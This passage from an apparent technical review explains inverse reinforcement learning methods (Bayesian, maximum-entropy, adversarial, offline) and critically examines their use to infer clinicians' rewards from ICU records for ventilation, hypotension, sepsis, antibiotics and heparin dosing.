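| Leave | 0.23 | 0.65 | 26% | 74% |
| Leave | 0.23 | 0.65 | 11% | 89% |
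| Raise | 0.77 | 0.35 | 22% | 78% |

The likelihood of all three choices is 0.041 under A and 0.148 under B. The third choice counts against B but doesn't rule it out, because under the model clinicians sometimes pick the lower-valued option.

The answer depends heavily on α. With α = 5, the same three choices raise the probability of B to 98%, because a highly consistent clinician pursuing A would hardly ever have left the rate alone twice. The answer also depends on the list of candidate rewards. A reward that penalizes the use of the nurse's time to change the rate might explain the choices equally well, but the calculation can't identify it unless someone has put it on the list.

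### An early clinical use, in diabetes

Asoh, Shiro and colleagues (2013), in *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment*, applied this method to real prescriptions. Their earlier model of diabetes treatment had used a simple reward based on a doctor's opinion, which they could not validate. For the new study, they used 801 treatment sequences, covering 32,198 events, from heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. The state was the patient's HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months, grouped as normal, medium or severe. The actions were 38 combinations of drug groups.

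Asoh and colleagues fixed the three rewards to add up to 1, and the method gave 0.98 to the medium level and 0.01 to each of the others. Taken at face value, this result means the doctors were trying to keep their patients moderately diabetic, which the researchers call counter-intuitive. They suggest that many patients were already at the medium level when they arrived, so keeping them there was the best the doctors could realistically do. They also suspect that their model was too simple, and they found that the best policy under the inferred reward did not resemble the doctors' prescriptions very closely.

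The likelihood formula in their paper points to another explanation. The denominator in the formula given earlier covers only the doses available in the patient's current state, so a bonus for being in that state cancels out. The denominator in Asoh and colleagues' formula covers all three states as well as all 38 drug combinations, so a reward can gain likelihood by giving a high value to the most common state, regardless of what the doctors prescribed. Since 65% of the observations were at the medium level, the 0.98 may largely reflect how common that level was, if the program followed the printed formula.

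### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with whole trajectories. Each trajectory ζ has a list of feature totals f(ζ), such as hours in range and hours above it, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·f(ζ). Many different patterns of behaviour could produce the clinicians' average totals. Ziebart and colleagues choose the pattern with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible while still matching those totals. When outcomes follow predictably from actions, it has the form

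P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

The partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over every possible trajectory, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its reward.

The objective is to find the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. If f̃ stands for the clinicians' average feature totals, the average log-likelihood and its gradient are

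L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

∇L(θ) = f̃ − E[f(ζ) | θ]

The gradient is the clinicians' average totals minus the totals that the current weights would produce. Suppose the clinicians' patients average 15 hours a day in range and 1 hour above it, while the policy implied by the current weights would give 18 hours in range and 3 above. The gradient is then −3 for hours in range and −2 for hours above. The algorithm lowers both weights, which reduces the reward for time in range and increases the penalty for time above it. It then computes the new policy and repeats the comparison until the totals match. If the reward is a neural network instead of a weighted sum, each update raises the reward of what the clinicians did and lowers the reward of what the current policy would do.

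There are too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm computes Z by working backwards from the final step. It then works forwards to find how often each state would occur. Both passes need the transition probabilities.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The routes it predicted for new trips shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 77.7% for the best version of a model that used the Bayesian method's choice rule and 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route. Road networks suit the method because a left turn always leads to the same street, whereas two patients can respond very differently to the same dose. The 2008 method handles random outcomes by assuming that the randomness has little effect on behaviour, which is doubtful for a clinician who doses cautiously because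 a patient's response is hard to predict.

Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, removes this assumption by modelling each choice as one made before the outcome is known. It uses a "soft" form of the equation for action values:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a))

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

The log of summed exponentials replaces the maximum in the ordinary Bellman equation, so the value of a dose takes into account that later choices will vary too. Economists had separately developed an equivalent model, called dynamic discrete choice, in which people always choose the best option but considerations that the analyst can't see affect each choice. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) proves that under standard assumptions the two models predict exactly the same behaviour. Dosing records therefore can't show whether clinicians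 vary their doses at random or for good reasons that nobody recorded.

### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid computing Z by training two models against each other. One is a policy. The other is a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a given choice came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

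D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The policy's own probability, π(a | s), is already known, so training the discriminator means learning the score f. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect its trajectories.
2. Train f so that the discriminator separates these trajectories from the recorded ones.
3. Improve the policy using log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, which works out to f − log π.

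The rounds continue until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's doses from the clinicians'. The score f then equals the logarithm of the probability that the clinicians would choose a given dose. A policy trained on this score will reproduce the clinicians' doses, but the score mixes what clinicians want with how their particular patients respond. Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled, and in several of their experiments, policies trained on one kept copying the expert after the environment had changed.

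Their solution is to split the score into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The first term, g, rewards being in a state. The other terms have the form of potential-based shaping, in which h represents how promising a state is. An aPTT of 52 seconds and rising is not a goal in itself, but it often leads to a state that is. Without h, the algorithm might treat reaching 52 seconds as one of the clinician's goals. Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, when outcomes are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state.

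In their experiments, the method matched a leading imitation method on ordinary tasks and did far better when the environment changed between training and testing. This is good evidence for the transfer argument, though the demonstrators were computer policies trained on a known reward. Dosing meets neither condition of the proof, because patients' responses are partly random and clinicians may object to a high dose in itself. A reward that depends only on the patient's state can penalise a drug only through its recorded effects. The most serious obstacle is that the first step of each round would mean giving patients doses chosen by a partly trained policy.

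### When nobody can try the policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that inverse reinforcement learning commonly assumes an algorithm can run policies in the environment without limit. Offline, it can't run them, which is a problem for all the methods above because each candidate reward implies a policy whose results must be evaluated. The Bayesian method needs the policy's action values, the maximum-entropy method its feature totals, and the adversarial method its trajectories. Researchers must therefore either simulate the policy with a dynamics model or estimate its value off-policy, and any error in these estimates affects the inferred reward.

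In the heparin example, suppose the dynamics model puts the chance of going above the range after a rate increase at 10% when it is really 20%, and the chance of landing in range at 80%. Suppose also that the clinicians knew the real risk and acted on it. Under the faulty model, raising the rate is better than leaving it even with reward B, so B explains the clinicians' caution less well and its probability falls from 78% to 69%. An algorithm that could adjust the penalty would have to increase it from 7 points to 23 to explain the same degree of caution. The learned reward would then misrepresent what clinicians value because of the model's error about heparin. If a hospital later combined that reward with an accurate dynamics model, a Boltzmann-rational policy with the same α would raise the rate in fewer than 1% of such cases.

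Methods that estimate action values directly from records have a similar problem. Riachi and colleagues explain that each candidate reward requires new action values, with the usual errors at doses that clinicians rarely gave. They suggest rejecting any reward whose policy chooses such doses, but this also rejects rewards that would justify departing from current practice.

A further error arises because each recorded dose has only one recorded outcome. A common way to fit action values is to minimise the squared gap between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′), where s′ is the state that happened to follow. Kang shows that this is biased because the average squared gap equals the true squared error plus γ² times the variance of V(s′). The algorithm is therefore partly minimising the natural variation between patients, so it tends towards values that make outcomes look more predictable than they are. Work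 by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and others in 2025 adds a correction for this bias.

Even with a perfectly inferred reward, researchers would still have to train and evaluate the final policy on old records. Chadi and Mousannif therefore suggest stopping once the reward is inferred and using it to show clinicians which variables seem to matter in good treatment. This is safer because no algorithm chooses a dose, although a faulty dynamics model could still distort the weights that clinicians see.

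### Offline methods in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods do not use a separate dynamics model. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) fit the reward and the action values together on data that include intensive-care records. They penalise action values that violate the soft Bellman equation on the recorded transitions. This enforces the equation only approximately, so they have to constrain the action values more strongly in other ways. They then hold the reward fixed and estimate how much unrecorded information about each patient would be needed to make the clinicians' choices look nearly optimal.

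Others break the problem into standard prediction tasks, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) explain in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that, under the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of the probability of each dose is a valid reward. It gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the clinicians' true reward would, so researchers can use it to compare policies without knowing which of the many possible rewards is right. However, it is also the entangled score that Fu and colleagues warned about, so it reveals little about what clinicians value and may mislead if patients start to respond differently.

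To obtain a specific reward, van der Laan and colleagues fix its average in each state by convention. They can then calculate valid confidence intervals for quantities that depend on the reward, which flexible methods have generally lacked. Their theory assumes that the discount factor is known and that every action has a probability above some fixed minimum in every state. Intensive-care records are likely to violate the second assumption, since clinicians will almost never give full-dose heparin to a patient who is bleeding heavily.

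*TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from people's rankings of trajectories, uses it to score every recorded step, and then trains a policy offline on the scored data. The recorded behaviour doesn't have to be optimal, but people must be able to judge which of two trajectories went better.

Transfer remains an active research problem. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) improves the chance that a reward will transfer by choosing the dynamics under which to observe the expert. In its offline variant, researchers select all the settings before seeing any demonstrations, but an expert must still perform in each one. Hospital researchers can't arrange for clinicians to treat patients whose bodies handle heparin in a chosen way. The closest alternative is to pool records from hospitals with different kinds of patients, which would require assuming that clinicians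 at all of them were pursuing the same goal.

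## What inferred rewards showed for sedation, low blood pressure and sepsis

Since 2019, several groups have applied these methods to intensive-care records from MIMIC. Nobody knows the true reward behind a clinician's doses, so the researchers judged their results indirectly. Most measured action matching. One team also asked an intensive-care doctor whether the reward made sense, and another estimated how many patients would die under the resulting policy.

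### Seven weights for ventilation and propofol

In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) studied when to take patients off a mechanical ventilator and how much propofol to give them. Removing the breathing tube too early risks complications, and removing it too late adds to the cost of care. They defined the parts of the reward by hand and inferred their weights from the data.

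The study started with 8,860 ventilated admissions in MIMIC-III. It excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or did not leave hospital successfully, and kept the 707 admissions in which the sedative was propofol, with 566 for training and 141 for testing. Every ten minutes, the policy chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four propofol levels to give, for a total of eight possible actions.

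The reward's thresholds came from the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania's guidelines for removing the breathing tube, although the clinicians in the records worked in Boston. For example, the guidelines call for a heart rate of at most 130 and a breathing rate of at most 30. The seven weights had to add up to 1.

| Part of the reward | Learned weight |
|---|---|
| Heart rate, breathing rate and blood acidity within range | 0.26 |
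| Penalty for sudden changes in those three signs | 0.06 |
| Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Staying off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it when oxygen criteria are not met | 0.08 |
| Staying on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for going back on the ventilator | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues first tried Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which compares average feature totals, but it never converged. They attributed this to the features, whose totals depend on how long a patient stays and how often the breathing tube is inserted and removed, which in turn depend on things like bed shortages. They then switched to the Bayesian method, which scores each choice separately. For each candidate set of weights, they estimated the action values with an offline Q-learning algorithm built on decision trees.

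A test of the result compared the learned weights with equal weights of one seventh each and with three random sets. The table gives the share of clinicians' choices that each policy matched on the test admissions.

| Weights | Ventilator | Propofol | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random, first set | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
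| Random, second set | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random, third set | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

Learning the weights raised agreement with clinicians by 0.4 percentage points over giving every part of the reward the same weight. The gap between learned and random weights is much larger, but most of it comes from the ventilator, where high agreement is easy to achieve. The test admissions averaged more than 1,000 ten-minute steps each. If clinicians changed the ventilator three times per admission, a rule that never changed it would match them 99.7% of the time. On propofol, the third set of random weights scored within 0.1 percentage points of the learned weights.

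The weights may have mattered so little for propofol because the drug is given mainly for sedation, yet none of the reward's seven parts or the state's 13 features covers how deeply sedated or how agitated the patient is.

Yu and colleagues conclude from the weights that doctors care most about keeping vital signs in range and avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. The second part doesn't fit their formula, in which the term for staying on the ventilator has a plus sign. With the learned weights, a patient who stays on for another ten minutes earns 0.28 and one who stays off earns at most 0.12, before vital signs are counted. The ventilator results also make more sense with the plus sign. If the 0.28 were a penalty, the learned weights should favor taking patients off more strongly than the three random sets of weights do, yet the learned weights produced the policy that matched the clinicians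 best. The random sets all give more weight to staying off than to staying on, and their policies matched badly. So the largest learned weight may mean roughly the opposite of what the paper concludes.

The first half is also weakly supported. The vital-signs part of the reward applies at every step and sums over three measurements, while the reward for coming off the ventilator applies only when that happens, so the sizes of their weights are not directly comparable. The paper reports only one set of weights, although the Bayesian method can give a range of plausible values for each, so readers can't tell whether 0.26 is reliably different from one seventh.

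The abstract also states that clinicians attend more to physiological stability than to oxygen criteria. This claim is based on which patient features most influenced the policies. Age, heart rate and breathing rate had the most influence under the learned weights, but also under equal weights, which were not inferred from clinicians' choices.

### Closer matching where treatment went worse

Yu and colleagues also grouped the test admissions by how well the patient had come off the ventilator. They called the data "expert" if the patient needed the breathing tube only once and passed the spontaneous breathing trials, which test whether a patient can breathe without the machine's help. The policy with learned weights matched 44.5% of propofol doses in this group, 48.5% for patients who needed the tube once but failed a trial, and 63.4% for those who needed it more than once.

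This result is awkward for a method meant to recover what experts want. Yu and colleagues argue that experts' rewards are harder to derive. In their view, non-experts' rewards lie far from the true one, and this larger bias lets the algorithm explore the space of possible rewards more easily.

That explanation is hard to accept because the equal-weight policy, which involved no exploration of rewards, showed almost the same gap, with 44.4% in the expert group and 62.8% in the group with repeated intubation. The second group must have been easier to match because of the patients, their doses or the way the algorithm learned action values. Patients who go back on the ventilator may have long stays with steady sedation, which are easier to predict and supply more of the training steps. The paper doesn't report dose patterns by group, so this is a guess.

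The labels are also doubtful. A patient may fail a breathing trial because of weak lungs rather than a mistake, so the expert group may contain the patients who were easier to treat. But if the labels are right, the study learned one reward from a mixture of good and bad decisions. According to *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 paper on building people's preferences into reinforcement learning, this approach requires, among other things, that clinicians' behaviour encode a coherent reward.

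*Smart Imitator*, a paper on learning from imperfect clinical decisions, points out that methods which keep only the actions that led to successful outcomes still assume those actions were optimal. Excluding patients who died does not ensure that the remaining doses were optimal, because a patient can receive too much propofol for a week and still go home.

### A reward that a doctor could read

The study of low blood pressure is a better test because it is much larger and a doctor reviewed the reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, used data from 16,502 MIMIC-III patients and modeled treatment as a choice every 30 minutes among the usual 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. They wanted to find goals that clinicians forget to mention. For instance, an intensivist might say that a vasopressor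 is meant to raise blood pressure, but not mention wanting to keep the dose low because too much of the drug can itself cause shock.

They adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning to stored records. To simulate a policy, they found recorded patients in a similar condition who had received the same dose, and used what happened next to one of them. This works badly for unusual doses, so they first trained a model to imitate clinicians' dosing and started the policy from there.

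Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also restricted the form of the reward. Intensivists had said they think of a measurement more as acceptable or worrying than as a point on a continuous scale. The reward therefore divides each indicator into low, medium and high, and gives a value to every combination. Both the boundaries and the values were learned from the data. To limit the number of combinations, the researchers consulted clinicians and kept only five indicators: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine and lactate. Five indicators give 243 combinations, while all 18 of the extracted measurements would give about 387 million. A penalty on the size of the values shrank all but about 73 of them to almost zero.

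On patients held back for testing, the imitation model matched 73.69% of the clinicians' dose combinations. Adversarial learning matched 71.08% with an unrestricted neural network as the reward and 64.43% with the readable reward, so making the reward readable lowered the match rate by nearly seven percentage points. Imitation should score highest on this measure because it is trained only to predict the clinician's dose. Most of the readable reward's errors were one dose level away from the clinician's choice, but it did worst at high doses, where a mistake is likely to matter most. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that five indicators are too few to explain what clinicians do in extreme cases. They also warn that the overall match rate is a poor summary because some dose combinations are far more common than others.

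They then showed the readable reward to a practising intensivist. He confirmed that vasopressors and fluids are meant to raise blood pressure and urine output, and the boundary for low urine output matched the point where he would act. The values for heart rate, lactate and creatinine also went in the direction he expected. The lower boundary for blood pressure, about 47 mm Hg, surprised him, but he thought it might still make sense as a level to avoid, since a doctor might act at 55 to keep a patient from reaching 47. The boundaries for the other indicators differed from his own, and he suggested that the signal was weak because the two treatments mainly target blood pressure and urine.

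He found it odd that, in the middle of the scale, the reward sometimes penalised a poor creatinine level more than poor blood pressure, since vasopressors and fluids can do little about creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez say this may be because the reward only approximates the clinicians' behaviour.

The intensivist's review is more informative than the matching figures, because he could have rejected the reward and did reject parts of it. But he mostly agreed with it at the extremes. Any handwritten reward would penalize low blood pressure with low urine output, so there was no need to infer that from 16,502 patients. Learned rewards are supposed to help with trade-offs, such as how much lactate to accept for better blood pressure, and those are in the middle of the scale. When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez ran the model again, the extreme values stayed much the same, but the order of the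 middle ones changed.

The reward depends only on the patient's five measurements, so it also can't represent a dislike of high vasopressor doses as such, which was the example that motivated the study.

In a follow-up, *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (2021), Chang, Adam and colleagues tried to keep the reward readable without limiting it to five indicators. They learned a separate curve for each indicator and added the curves together. A doctor can look at the blood-pressure curve and see where it peaks. But the curves can't interact, so high lactate counts the same whether blood pressure is normal or very low. In a simulated sepsis task with a known additive reward, the simulated expert's policy earned −0.883 and the learned policy earned −0.894. They report that on real hypotension records, the curves agreed with several clinical guidelines, while the usual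 weighted sum often contradicted the guidelines.

### Sepsis, with indicators chosen for their link to death

In sepsis, researchers disagree about which indicators belong in the reward as well as how to weight them. A 2019 poster by Yu and colleagues proposed using mortality data to identify some of the indicators, and Yu and Huang (2023) developed the idea in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*. They use a "mini-tree" to look for the measurements that most influence whether patients die, then use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to set the weights on the chosen indicators.

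The mini-tree picked two measurements, the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood and prothrombin time, a test of how quickly blood clots. Yu and Huang combined these with two pairs of indicators taken from the Sepsis-3 consensus definitions of sepsis and septic shock. One pair was SOFA and quick SOFA, a shorter version of the score. The other was mean arterial pressure and lactate. Each reward had the form

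r = Σᵢ Wᵢ · tanh(Sᵢ)

where Sᵢ is the change in an indicator over one hour and Wᵢ is its weight. Yu and Huang trained a fluid and vasopressor policy for each pair and each combination of pairs. They then estimated each policy's return and converted it to a death rate, using the relation between returns and deaths in the historical records.

| Indicators in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
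| SOFA and quick SOFA | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| Blood oxygen and prothrombin time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood oxygen and prothrombin time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, blood oxygen and prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' own treatment | 14.5% |

The 95% intervals extend about half a percentage point either way, so by this estimate the best policy clearly has lower mortality than the clinicians, but no patient received its doses. Estimated mortality also depends on the choice of indicators. It ranges from 11.3% to 17.2% across the table's rows, all of which use inferred weights, and is highest with blood pressure and lactate, which many handwritten rewards rely on.

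Yu and Huang say the best combination balances short-term effects against long-term mortality. This explanation is less convincing because pairing the mini-tree's indicators with SOFA gave an estimate of 13.9%, barely below the clinicians' figure. Adding SOFA and quick SOFA to the best reward made the estimate worse. Yu and Huang compared seven rewards and gave no reason to expect this pattern, so some of it may be due to chance in training.

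The paper doesn't report the weights it learned, so readers can't check whether the reward favours patients getting better or worse. The formula uses the fall in SOFA but the rise in lactate and in prothrombin time. Both rises are bad signs, so unless the method gave them negative weights, the reward favours patients getting worse on those two measures.

The tanh was also a human choice, and it may have shaped the reward as much as the weights did. If blood pressure is entered in mm Hg, a rise of 2 mm Hg, which could easily be noise, contributes 96% of the maximum possible blood pressure reward, and a rise of 20 mm Hg contributes hardly any more.

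These rewards are also a doubtful explanation of what clinicians did. Clinicians most often gave high doses of both treatments. The policies trained on all seven rewards most often recommended medium doses, and overall they recommended about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor. A Boltzmann-rational clinician makes mistakes but should still choose the best dose most often in any given condition. A large, consistent shift towards lower doses therefore suggests that the clinicians were pursuing something these rewards leave out, or that the action values were wrong. Yu and Huang present the lower doses as an improvement. They may be one, but the support for them would then come from the mortality estimate rather than the clinicians' expertise.

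The patient selection is also unclear. The 2019 poster describes the method as learning from "presumably optimal" treatment. The 2023 paper says it excluded patients with a failed treatment process but doesn't define the phrase. It can't mean death, because 2,032 of the 14,012 included patients died. The mini-tree can't identify predictors of death without records of patients who died. It is harder to justify using those records as examples of good treatment, though some of those patients probably received excellent care.

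The intensivist's comment about creatinine also points to another weakness in the mini-tree's choices. Fluids and vasopressors may be unable to change a measurement that predicts death very well. Prothrombin time, for example, may help predict who will die and still be a poor guide to the next dose.

### Rewards over "what if" outcomes

Apart from the curves of Chang and colleagues, which score predicted outcomes, the rewards described so far score a patient's measurements after they happen. Bica, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, start from the idea that clinicians compare what would happen under each available treatment. Their reward for treatment a, given the patient's whole history h, is

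R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h]

Here Y(a) is the list of measurements that would follow treatment a, E is the expected value, and w holds one weight per measurement. The paper's example is a cancer treatment that shrinks a tumour but causes side effects, both scaled from 0 to 1. A patient would have a tumour of 0.4 and side effects of 0.5 with treatment, compared with 0.6 and 0.2 without it. A doctor with weights of −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects scores treatment at −0.43 and no treatment at −0.48, so the doctor treats. If the weights are reversed, the scores are −0.47 and −0.32, and the doctor does not treat.

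It is hard to estimate what would have happened under a treatment the patient didn't get. Doctors give more treatment to patients who are getting worse, so a simple model may estimate that the treatment is harmful. Bica and colleagues use a neural network designed to correct for this bias. The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which is a strong assumption for hospital charts. Using the patient's whole history is an improvement over the studies above, whose states mostly describe the patient at one moment.

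The first test of the method used 10,000 simulated patients treated by an artificial expert with known weights of −0.3 and −0.7. Over ten runs, the method recovered these weights better than the alternatives did. A version that ignored patients' histories failed to recover them. So the method can work when the expert uses a weighted sum of the right outcomes, but nobody can guarantee that real doctors do.

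The clinical case concerned 6,631 MIMIC-III patients who received antibiotics. The decision was whether to give antibiotics, which is simpler than choosing a dose. The method put the largest weight on reducing temperature and the next largest on white blood cell count. These weights agree with medical guidelines, since fever and a high white cell count are standard signs of a possible serious infection. The method's policy matched 83.4% of the doctors' decisions, while the four alternatives matched between 70.1% and 77.5%.

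That agreement gives the method only limited support, because a plain prediction model would probably also find that doctors give antibiotics to patients with a fever. Inferring a reward adds the claim that doctors prescribe antibiotics to bring the temperature down, but the clinical data can't easily show whether that is the goal or the fever is just what prompts the prescription. Bica and colleagues present the weights as a description of how doctors effectively behave, useful for auditing and comparing practice, and do not assume that doctors reason this way.

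Chang and colleagues object to the weighted sum itself. Doctors usually want a measurement to stay within a range, such as a temperature between 36 and 38 °C, but a single weight can only favor higher values or lower ones. If the weight favors lower temperatures, 34 °C scores better than 37 °C. Bica and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that experts could transform the outcomes before the method weights them. They also note that the weights stay fixed over time, although a doctor's priorities may change as a patient recovers.

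### How much people still decided

In most of these studies, people chose the indicators and only the weights came from the data. Yu, Liu and Zhao took their indicators from hospital guidelines and fixed the thresholds too. Yu and Huang used the mini-tree to select two indicators, but took the others from the definitions of sepsis and decided which combinations to try. Bica and colleagues chose which outcomes to follow. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez consulted clinicians about the five indicators, then learned the boundaries and values from the data. This work partly answers the objection that the weights in handwritten rewards are arbitrary. The objection that designers may leave out something important still applies almost unchanged, as the missing sedation level shows.

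Inferring a reward with fewer assumptions about its form can produce implausible results. In *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024) sorted MIMIC-IV patients' conditions into 200 groups and used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to give each group its own reward, with no formula linking the reward to blood pressure or any other variable. Some of the results were sensible. Among 4,488 patients with low blood pressure, lactate averaged 1.95 mmol/L in the 25 groups with the highest reward and 4.53 in the 25 with the lowest. But mean blood pressure was 69 mm Hg in the highest groups and 75 in the lowest, a strange preference for doctors treating low blood pressure. In sepsis, patients in the highest groups were breathing 97% oxygen on average, against 91% in the lowest. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and needing nearly pure oxygen is a sign of severe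 illness, so a clinician would reject a handwritten reward that favoured it.

The unrestricted network that Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez trained is the most flexible reward, since it isn't limited to five indicators or a weighted sum. When they tried to summarise it with a decision tree of 243 branches, the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. They had no clear way to show the network to the intensivist, so he reviewed only the readable reward.

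## A reward learned from heparin records alone

In *OMG-RL* (Offline Model-based Guided Reward Learning), Yooseok Lim and Sujee Lee say they estimate the reward for heparin dosing purely from clinicians' dosing data, without predefined clinical indicators. They contrast this with the sepsis and propofol studies by Yu and colleagues, which weighted a short list of measurements. Lim and Lee's reward is a neural network that takes in the patient's state and the dose and outputs a number. They don't specify which measurements matter or what range is healthy.

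Lim and Lee give two reasons for wanting a reward learned from records. First, heparin guidelines differ between conditions such as venous thromboembolism and coronary artery disease, and clinicians also allow for emergencies, other illnesses, genetic factors and other drugs. Second, they think hospitals use too many drugs for anyone to build a dedicated reward for each. Heparin is convenient for testing the idea because the learned reward can be compared with an existing handwritten one, the aPTT formula of Nemati and colleagues. But nearly every test of the learned reward involves that formula, which makes the results hard to interpret.

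### The records and the simulator

The data appear to be the same as in a companion study, Lim, Park and Lee (2024): 1,911 MIMIC-III admissions of 1,838 people, with hourly steps, 16 state variables and six dose levels. Each record covers 7 to 72 hours from the first dose. Lim and Lee filled gaps by carrying the last value forward or by estimating it from similar patients. The state includes neither the aPTT nor the heparin the patient has already received.

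The invented patient's clinician raised the rate at hour 6 because the aPTT was 52 seconds and left it alone at hour 12 because the aPTT was 74. The algorithm isn't given the aPTT, so if the patient's other measurements were the same at both times, it gets the same state with two different decisions and has to treat the difference as chance. It also can't determine how long the infusion has been running.

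To run policies offline, Lim and Lee built a simulator from the records. They trained seven neural networks to predict the next hour's state and reward from the current state and dose, and kept the best five. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Start from a recorded patient state and let the current policy choose a dose. One of the five networks, picked at random, predicts the next hour. Continue for up to 20 hours.
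2. Adjust the reward network so that it scores recorded treatment higher and simulated treatment lower.
3. Re-estimate the value of each dose under the new reward.
4. Improve the policy using those values.

All five networks reached a prediction loss below 0.2, but this is easier than it sounds. Laboratories test blood only a few times a day, so when the records repeat each result until the next test, most lab values don't change from one hour to the next. A network that always predicted "no change" would often be right about these values but would be useless for choosing a dose. The one-hour loss also doesn't show how far errors build up over 20 simulated hours.

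### How the reward network learns

The second step uses guided cost learning, a form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016. It estimates the partition function from a sample of the courses of treatment that the current policy produces. If r(τ) is the total learned reward over a course τ, the update to the network follows the gradient

∇L = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇r(τᵢ) − Σⱼ wⱼ ∇r(τⱼ) / Σⱼ wⱼ

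wⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ)) / [π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …]

The first term averages over N recorded courses and raises their reward, while the second averages over the simulated courses and lowers theirs. The weights wⱼ correct for the policy not producing courses in the proportions the maximum-entropy model requires. A simulated course gets more weight if its reward is high, and also if the policy was unlikely to choose its doses, since the sample will contain too few courses like it.

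For example, one short simulated course has a total reward of 2, and the policy had a 50% chance of choosing its doses. Another has a total reward of 1, and the policy had a 10% chance of choosing its doses. Their weights are e²/0.5 = 14.8 and e¹/0.1 = 27.2, so the second course gets 65% of the total weight despite its lower reward.

These weights become unstable over longer courses. Suppose two 20-hour courses have equal rewards, but the policy gave each hourly dose a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The second course then gets about 38 times as much weight as the first (1.2²⁰). A few simulated patients can therefore dominate an update.

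Lim and Lee also add recorded courses to the simulated batch, because training may not settle if the early batches are small. The added courses stabilise training because, when the network raises the reward of a recorded course, it also raises that course's weight in the second average, which pushes the reward back down.

Fu and colleagues showed that a reward learned as an unrestricted function of the state and the dose can reflect how patients respond as well as what clinicians want. The reward network in *OMG-RL* has this form, so its reward is not guaranteed to carry over to patients who respond differently to heparin.

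### Keeping the policy near the records

The third and fourth steps use COMBO (conservative offline model-based policy optimization). It guards against a policy that exploits mistakes in the simulator. If the five networks wrongly predict that a very high dose is safe for a patient with few platelets, ordinary training would push the policy towards that dose, and no real patient would be there to correct it. COMBO therefore chooses action values that minimise

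α (average Q over simulated choices − average Q over recorded choices) + ½ · average (Q − target)²

The first term lowers the value of doses that the policy picks in simulation and raises the value of doses that clinicians gave. The constant α sets the strength of this effect. The last term uses the usual target, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Half of its data comes from the simulator and half from the records.

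This caution is sensible, but it makes the results harder to interpret. COMBO draws the policy towards clinicians' doses whatever the reward is, so a policy with a poor reward may still dose fairly well. Yu, Liu and Zhao tested their learned weights for propofol against random ones, and one random set did almost as well. Training with a random reward network as a control here would help to show how much the learned reward adds to the effect of COMBO itself.

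### What happened to the aPTT

The policy's total learned reward rose over 200 training episodes, as expected, since the system trains the policy to raise it. The reward network also changes during training, so some of the rise may come from a change in the reward's scale.

Lim and Lee also scored the same policies with the 2016 aPTT formula, and this score rose too as the policy was trained to maximise the learned reward. They conclude that the learned reward accurately reflects the tendencies of the handwritten one.

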